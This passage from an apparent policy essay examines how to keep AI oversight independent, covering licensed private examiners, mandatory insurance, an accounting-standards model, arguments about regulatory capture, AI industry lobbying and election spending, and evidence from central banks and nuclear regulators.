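The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who calls it "regulatory markets". The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it as a system in which the government licenses private regulators and holds them to safety standards, and developers must pay one of them for oversight. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a variant called "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

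A regulatory market works best when failures are common enough to count. If private regulators inspected lifts, the government could compare accident rates and withdraw the licence of the worst inspector. AI catastrophes are too rare for this. A careless regulator whose clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. It could win clients by being cheaper and less demanding, and the government might never notice. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to do without.

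Several states are trying versions of the idea. Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on private examiners. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, said in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

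With a register, the public can see who the auditors are and a state can remove any that break the rules, but a developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on it. The Frontier Act could also limit what California does next, because it would bar states from imposing new independent verification duties on developers. Representative Trahan's office lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois among the act's targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

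On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

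Anthropic's draft has some advantages for independence. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence that the government could threaten to withdraw, and a federal judge is harder for a president to influence than a Commerce Secretary. But nobody would check whether an evaluator was competent or free of ties to the developer. The Frontier Act also lets the Secretary stop a model first and hear the developer's arguments later, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge first, using evidence that is mostly in the developer's hands. An ambiguous finding like METR's in October would almost certainly not be enough.

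The White House accord of September 2026 is even less demanding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it was assessing, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may conduct them, but the accord does leave these questions open.

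### The accounting-standards model

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, agrees with President Trump that a federal AI agency can't work, because the president would control it. He would rather follow the example of accounting standards. In 1973 the accounting profession set up a committee in London to write international standards, and it operated like a club for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. Since 2001 the board members who write the standards have worked full-time, given up their ties to firms and been paid by a foundation they don't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. For AI, a similar board would set requirements for frontier developers, and auditors would check whether they had met them.

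In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who in turn appoint the board. Gadinis describes it as a veto only over who sits on the board, which makes politicians seem one step closer to the board than they are.

The design gives inspectors a common standard to inspect against, which California's registry of inspectors does not. It is also less exposed to presidential influence than the Frontier Act, because no American official would appoint the people who write the standard. But governments can pressure a private board too. In October 2008, with banks close to collapse, the European Union threatened to write its own exception to the rules on valuing financial assets. The London board relaxed the rules within days, without its normal consultation. A government might similarly threaten to stop recognising the AI standard unless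 the board approved a national champion's model.

Companies also had a strong incentive to follow shared accounting standards, because those that wanted to sell shares in many countries needed accounts that foreign regulators would accept. AI developers can sell their models almost everywhere without a safety certificate, so a standards board would need some government to make its standard mandatory. Separating the board from its funders also doesn't make auditors independent of the companies they audit. In accounting, companies still pay their own auditors, and Gadinis's plan for AI wouldn't necessarily change that.

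### Should insurers hire the examiners?

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection to independent verification organisations (IVOs) is that, in the leading proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so an examiner with high standards could lose business to one with lower standards. The institute recommends mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premiums, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to look for problems.

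An insurer may want more safety than a developer would choose for itself. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their added safety, whereas a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer with several AI developers as clients would likewise gain from research that made all of them safer.

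The main limit is that an insurer cares only about losses it has to pay. Suppose that each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $100 billion, and that the law requires $5 billion of cover. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer bears only $5 million of this. If a $50 million programme of tests could prevent the accident, the insurer wouldn't buy it, even though it would be worth the money to society. The insurer would also pay only if the developer were legally liable, so insurance fits badly with proposals that reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits. And the law would have to stop developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since they would then be paying their own examiner again.

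Insurers may not want the job of assessing AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that they are excluding AI from their policies. Insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, so the paper proposes a national incident database. It also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop could persuade insurers to return, but it would also leave them with less to lose from a careless assessment.

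Supporters of IVOs have partial answers to the objection about hired referees. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate entities, so an examiner couldn't lower the official standard to please a client. It could still be generous in deciding whether the client met that standard. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article, a member of Fathom's team compares an IVO's work to a crash test of the product, rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its word. A crash test leaves less room for generosity than an opinion on a company's procedures, but under the Frontier Act, IVOs would mainly assess procedures, such as a developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring.

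The threat of losing a licence is a better safeguard against leniency, since an examiner without a licence would lose all its clients, not just one. But it depends on an Under Secretary who is willing to revoke licences, and on someone noticing the leniency before it is exposed by a disaster. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, for instance by overlooking the harms that affect people most.

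Supporters can also argue that insurers need IVOs, which the article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommends licensing. An insurer has a good reason to measure the risk accurately, but that doesn't mean it can. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

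Congress could combine the two ideas by requiring developers to carry insurance and letting the insurer choose, pay and dismiss the IVO. The IVO would then work for a company that loses money, up to the policy limit, when the IVO misses a danger. The insurer would again have little reason to want bad news about harm above that limit, so a public authority would still have to check the IVO's work.

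## The case that capture cannot be designed away

Protected commissions, regulators under elected leaders and licensed private examiners all rest on the hope that a well-drafted law can keep an industry from steering its overseers. Two groups of critics think this hope is naive, but they draw opposite conclusions. Free-market critics want governments to have fewer discretionary powers, so that companies have less to capture. Critics of corporate power want strong regulation and want to limit companies' access to the people who write it.

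### How safety rules could protect large developers

R Street, a free-market think tank, bases its argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because legal sellers had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. R Street accepts that many advocates are sincere, and the theory doesn't require the two groups to coordinate.

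The mechanism starts when advocates persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous and the lawmakers pass costly rules. Suppose the required tests and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. This is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Some small companies give up, and the large ones can then charge more. A large developer that foresees this has a reason to support the rules and to help write them. It already employs lobbyists and technical experts, while companies that don't exist yet can't lobby.

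R Street thinks the temptation is strong because competition is fierce. It cites research showing that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a broader case against laws written for particular technologies. It draws on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians, officials and companies pursue their own interests in politics as people do in markets. A badly designed rule may bring large gains to a few companies while each voter loses very little, so the companies fight for it and the voters don't notice. Dickinson adds that regulators have to guess how a technology will develop, and that their procedures make it hard to correct a wrong guess. He would rely mostly on general laws about negligence, contracts, fraud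 and crime, and change them rarely.

Whether safety rules hurt small companies depends on whom they cover. The Frontier Act would require an outside examiner only for developers with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending, so a startup would pay nothing. ControlAI's plan is a better example of what R Street fears, because it would also require companies that build applications on someone else's model to get licences. Even under that plan, the licence may not be the main obstacle to competing with the largest developers. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, $20 million for compliance adds only 2%.

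### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

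Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes a long statement in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, affirmed the company's support for AI startups. Anthropic had a reasonable defence, because it had endorsed California's frontier safety law, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks was also not a neutral judge, since investors in startups gain from light regulation. Wei and colleagues had already warned that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture.

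Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, is stronger evidence of self-interest, but it suggests the company wanted weaker oversight rather than rules that would burden its rivals. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would probably have asked for licensed examiners and broad powers to block models, and the draft had neither. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests seem to have won out over its safety concerns.

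Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence but doesn't accept it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would settle for.

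R Street's theory can explain the draft, since it also predicts that companies will support mild rules to head off harsher ones. But if supporting either strict or mild rules counts as a sign of a capture strategy, a company's position on regulation provides little evidence of its motives.

### What policy experts said about industry influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had seen AI policy being made, including congressional staffers, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table below gives the six most common answers and three that few experts chose.

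| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steer research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
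| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship, events and personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting can be as simple as telling officials repeatedly that regulation would help China win an AI race. A former congressional staffer described a subtler form, in which companies move a political argument into technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military knows them better than anyone else and can always produce more.

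The interviews offer little support for the market critics' mechanism. Most of the experts who discussed the outcomes of capture feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three raised competition between companies, and two of those doubted that it explained much. One said developers weren't trying to protect their markets because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now have billions of dollars in revenue. The other said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that argument is at least as convincing today.

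These counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews predate almost all the AI industry's election spending, so donations might rank higher now.

### Capture in 100 news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 100 news articles. They used a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, which they drew partly from research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the researchers and other experts had shared among themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and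 the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

The researchers recorded 249 instances. The most common category was influence over public debate and knowledge, for example by hyping a technology or playing down its risks. The second most common was "elusion of law", in which companies ignore or misinterpret laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour. Among the arguments that accompanied these tactics, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

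Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. The team built the experts' collection from articles about capture, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how common capture is. The Reuters figure could be too low, because reporters often don't see lobbying.

The coding also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44 and had no mechanism in common on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a classification, but another team using the same list could easily reach a total well above or below 249.

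Many of the 249 instances also don't fit the definition of capture as policy that harms the public because of industry influence. A company that breaks copyright law has captured a regulator only if it induced officials to look away. Birhane and colleagues' label for governments that adopt the industry's framing could also apply to an official who repeats an industry argument after finding it correct. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of the mechanisms changed a regulatory outcome. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency therefore relies on more than the article counts.

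### Lobbying and election spending

Financial disclosures are firmer evidence, at least of how hard companies are trying to influence government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than the roughly $4.7 million they spent a year earlier. It puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, around half of it from 2026.

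Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, while Google's was about the same as in previous years. These totals cover all lobbying, and Google and Meta lobby on much besides AI.

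Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, their leaders and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

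The industry spent this money on opposing causes. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, though Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

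The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a winner who opposed regulation.

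After that, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

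However, election results may understate what the money achieved. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. AI donors may have had a similar effect before they spent anything. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Spending reports won't show whether a legislator dropped a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was.

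### Influence and captured outcomes

Companies are clearly trying to influence AI policy, and officials are listening to them. To prove capture, a critic must also show that a particular decision would have been different without the companies' influence, and that the public is worse off as a result.

Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working with industry participants, weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Researchers might be able to tell from successive drafts and meeting records whether companies caused this, but not whether the change was bad. Someone who cares most about fundamental rights will think it was, while someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes may prefer a narrower code that a small office can enforce. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed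 named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

The two groups of critics also use different benchmarks. R Street judges policy largely by its effects on competition and innovation, and Birhane and colleagues by its effects on rights and public welfare. R Street would suspect that incumbents were behind a decision by Congress to require strict licences for AI models, while Birhane and colleagues would suspect the same of a decision to leave testing to the companies. So the two groups can agree that influence is everywhere and still disagree about almost every example of capture.

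Legislators could settle part of this by writing the goal into law before companies start lobbying over particular models. A law might require a regulator to prioritize preventing mass-casualty accidents over releasing models quickly. Outsiders could then judge the regulator's decisions by that goal rather than by their own. Companies would lobby over the goal too, but they would have to do it in public and without knowing which future models it would affect.

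### Removing the regulator

Without a regulator, developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough, so they can get the answer they want without influencing an official. Even a heavily influenced regulator can do better than that. In the earlier invented example, a regulator that copies the developer's judgment half the time still catches 40% of the dangers the developer misses.

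Market critics can rightly reply that the example omits the small companies that regulation may drive out of the market. They can also rightly reply that a captured regulator can do worse than catch nothing, because its approval may reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful, or help a negligent company in court. These are reasons to abolish a strongly captured regulator. But the evidence on AI doesn't show capture that strong, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think US policy was captured at all.

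Dickinson's alternative has an advantage for independence, because federal judges serve for life and a judge who hears one case about an AI company has little reason to seek its favour. Plaintiffs can also force the company to hand over documents. Lawsuits may work well for fraud or defamation, where the victim knows about the harm and the company can pay for it. They work badly for a pathogen that kills thousands of people, because the lawsuit comes after the deaths and a company can't pay more than it owns.

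R Street would rely on private bodies that compete for the public's trust, citing insurers and credit-rating agencies as models. But the rating agencies are a poor example, because they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, even though they had reputations to protect.

Doing without an AI regulator would not remove the government's discretion either. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline, although the United States had no AI regulator. Presidents would keep this power and their control over government contracts, and companies would still have reason to seek favours from the people who use these powers. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal could leave officials less discretion than they have now.

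### Keeping companies out

Birhane and colleagues accept that regulators should listen to industry's concerns. But they draw on work about tobacco that calls for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between officials and companies. For example, the guidelines for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty advise governments to deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly.

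A ban on industry participation suits tobacco because health officials can establish that smoking kills without the industry's help. AI officials are in a weaker position because the developer has the model, the records of its training and the logs of what it did inside the company. METR needed non-public examples from Anthropic to learn that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable for this reason. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange's experts mixed useful information with points that served the company, and a ban would have kept out both.

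Banning companies from rule-making would also miss most of the influence that the two studies describe. Of the six channels that Wei and colleagues' experts named most often, a ban would directly close only advocacy. Companies could still set the agenda through speeches, published safety policies and the research they fund. The two most common categories in the articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, influence over public debate and elusion of law, don't depend on access to rule-makers either. And a ban on every company would silence the startups that R Street worries about, because they can't afford think tanks or advertising campaigns.

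A more promising approach is to make companies supply evidence without letting them decide what it means. Developers would have to hand over test results and answer questions, but officials would write the tests and set the passing scores. One of Wei and colleagues' European experts thought the most important stage might be before a draft exists, because the first framing largely determines what the law will look like. Officials could therefore consult academics and public-interest groups before drafting, and ask companies to comment only once there is a text. They would still need enough expertise to recognise when a company's technical objection is an attempt to change the goal.

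## Do legal protections keep a regulator's judgement independent?

Supporters of an insulated AI regulator assume that fixed terms and limits on dismissal change how officials behave. Some opponents object to insulation on principle, and data can't settle that objection. Others expect politicians to get their way regardless of the law. Researchers have been testing that claim for decades, mostly by studying central banks, because inflation roughly indicates whether a bank resisted its government.

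### Central banks

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 OECD countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to lower inflation without making these much worse. But they scored independence mainly from central bank laws, which a government may ignore.

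In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) tried to measure independence in practice as well as in law. They scored the laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 points, such as the governor's term and how much the bank could lend to the government. They also counted how often each country changed its governor. A government that replaces governors often can pick obedient ones, and a governor who expects to be gone in a year has little reason to plan beyond the next election.

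In Argentina, the central bank governor's legal term was four years, but governors by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. They lasted about a year on average. Across the whole sample, a country's score for legal independence had almost no correlation with how often it changed its governor.

In industrial countries, stronger legal protection for central banks went with lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimate that the difference between Norway's weak law and West Germany's strong one corresponds to about three percentage points of inflation a year. In developing countries, the law made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. Their figures imply that if a developing country with a new governor every four years had 11% inflation, a similar country with a new one every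 two years would have about 20%.

In the industrial countries, limits on central bank lending to the government accounted for the whole result, while rules on appointing and dismissing the governor added nothing significant. This may be because outsiders can easily see when a bank breaks a lending limit, whereas a governor can give in to a minister without breaking any rule. The closest equivalent to a lending limit in AI would be a duty to publish test results by a fixed date. The comparison is imperfect because lending to the government can itself cause inflation, so limiting it can help directly, while a duty to publish doesn't ensure that the tests are done honestly.

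Economists have disputed nearly every step of the argument that these correlations are causal. Cukierman and colleagues themselves found that causation probably runs both ways. Rapid turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but high inflation also predicted more turnover, perhaps because it discredits the bank. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), a working paper that adds data from the 1990s, reports that turnover was often no longer significant once other explanations were included. Where it was still significant, the result depended on countries with very high inflation.

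Japan fits the theory poorly. Its central bank had one of the weakest legal positions in the industrial world, yet inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s, apparently because the finance ministry that influenced the bank also strongly opposed inflation. Cargill's *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank* (1996) argued that the records of the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve contradict the supposed link. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes a related criticism, that the law may be only the immediate cause of low inflation. Voters who fear inflation, for example, may demand both strong legal protection for the bank and stable prices.

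Comparing countries before and after a reform avoids some of these problems. *When Does Policy Reform Work* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that inflation fell after central bank reforms mainly where politicians already faced moderate limits on their power. Countries with strong limits had little to fix. British inflation, for instance, was already low before the Bank of England became independent in 1998. Governments that faced only weak limits could ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy.

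Acemoglu and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result. Many governments reformed the central bank as part of a wider effort to reduce inflation, and in several countries inflation had begun to fall years before the reform. The difference between countries with weak and moderate limits was also not statistically clear.

"When Does Policy Reform Work? The Case of Central Bank Independence" found some signs of a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one tool make more use of another. After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose. A president who could no longer influence an AI regulator's findings might similarly turn to export controls or government contracts.

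Newer work contradicts part of the older pattern. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that central bank independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run, and more in developing countries than elsewhere. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* also considers independence more important for explaining the fall in inflation in emerging and developing economies. The disagreement may come partly from the dates, since Cukierman and colleagues' data end in 1989, before many of these countries strengthened their laws. In the St. Louis Fed's figures, the number of emerging and developing economies with weak legal independence fell from 32 in the 1980s to six in 2003.

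### Loyal appointees

A government that can't dismiss a central bank governor can still choose a loyal one. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It scores each new governor's independence based on ties to the government, press coverage at the time, and the opinions of 262 academic economists.

Where central banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, stronger legal protections for the governor went with more political appointments rather than more independent governors. This may be because politicians benefit more from appointing a loyal governor when the next government can't easily remove them. The tendency was weaker in countries that were trying to join the EU or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, where outsiders were watching.

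The choice of governor also seems to matter for policy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the governor's independence was associated with inflation that was 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. Governments with high inflation and debt may be more inclined to appoint loyal governors, so Ioannidou and colleagues don't claim that these governors caused the worse results.

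The finding points to a risk for Sunstein's proposed AI commission. If a president couldn't dismiss its members, each appointment would matter more, and a company with a model awaiting approval would have more reason to lobby over it. Congress would therefore need to consider how members are chosen as carefully as how they can be dismissed.

### Other regulators

Ordinary regulators are probably a better guide to AI than central banks, which have a clearer goal and more prestige. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, studied the 16 Western European agencies mentioned at the start, where law and practice were only weakly linked. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which rates how fully each agency counts as independent and then looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for independence.

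An agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of veto players in its country (parties or institutions that must agree before a policy can change) mattered more for its independence in practice than its formal independence did. Gilardi and Maggetti explain that the combination of several veto players and strong legal protection was associated with independence from politicians. They link network membership to independence from companies, because regulators abroad can supply expertise and act as allies. Government bodies that test AI are only a few years old, but several already share methods through an international network founded in 2024.

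In *Shall the law set them free*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger sample, 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They used the dates of service of 321 chief executives to combine two signs of political control: how often an agency changed its chief executive, and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. On average, 9% of changes of government were followed by a new chief executive within that time.

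Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An agency one standard deviation above average in legal protection scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in actual independence. A similar difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, had about twice the effect. Hanretty and Koop estimate that Greece's financial regulator would need both one of the strongest statutes in the sample and a rule of law as strong as Norway's to become as independent as Germany's.

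The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hanretty and Koop also found almost no correlation between law and practice (0.03) before they adjusted for differences between countries. Gilardi's earlier research may explain why. He found that European governments gave regulators more legal protection where there were few veto players and much political uncertainty. If the most threatened agencies get the strongest laws, a simple comparison will hide a real benefit.

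But the benefit may also depend on how Hanretty and Koop measured independence. When they counted new chief executives within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of the law was no longer statistically significant. Turnover is an imperfect sign of independence, because a chief executive who pleases every government may stay for decades. Hanretty and Koop found no sign of this in the biographies of the longest-serving chief executives, but biographies are unlikely to record every concession.

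In most of their examples of political interference, the government waited until the official's term ended and declined to reappoint them, rather than dismissing them. When Britain replaced the head of its Office of Fair Trading around 2000, some observers thought the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for investigations. A single long term would remove the temptation to please the government in order to be reappointed. The AI board in Senator Warner's July bill would instead have short, renewable terms, so members who wanted to stay would have a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

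Regulators can also lose independence as they become powerful. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher) found that European regulators were well insulated from party politics, but the evidence on their insulation from business was more mixed. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) later described how national politicians had politicised regulators of markets such as communications and energy after giving them significant powers.

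Even a law that protects officials' judgement may not improve their decisions. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) summarises research on European competition authorities, which found that their formal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. The author acknowledges that actual independence might matter even where formal independence didn't. Both outcomes are also only indirectly related to the authorities' daily work, so an effect would have to be large to show up.

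### Separating regulation from promotion

Another protection is to separate the regulator from the officials who promote the industry. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of playing down safety problems, and hearings in the early 1970s revealed that some of its experts doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress replaced the commission with two new agencies, one for research and promotion and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for safety.

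The old habits persisted after the split, partly because the NRC inherited its staff from the old commission. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny concluded that the promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated.

Japan kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power together for much longer. When a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the main safety regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012, a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators had been captured, partly because TEPCO knew far more than they did.

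However, one of the inquiry's most damaging examples involved Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside that ministry and separate from the industry's promoters. The commission was supposed to provide a second check. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, decided that they needn't, and asked the operators to draft the justification. A long loss of power later led to the meltdowns at Fukushima.

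After the Fukushima accident, Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 and restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. The refusal is better evidence of independence than the statute alone, but the accident had also changed public opinion, so it is hard to know how much the new law contributed.

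### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC has the kind of protection many people want for an AI regulator. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the statute allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving any of these reasons. The *Slaughter* ruling a year later probably made the limit on removal unenforceable.

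A month before the dismissal, the president had ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. He wanted to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. In September 2025 the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that they thought they could lose their jobs if they got in the way. This is close to the "prior compliance" that worried the EU's Court of Justice.

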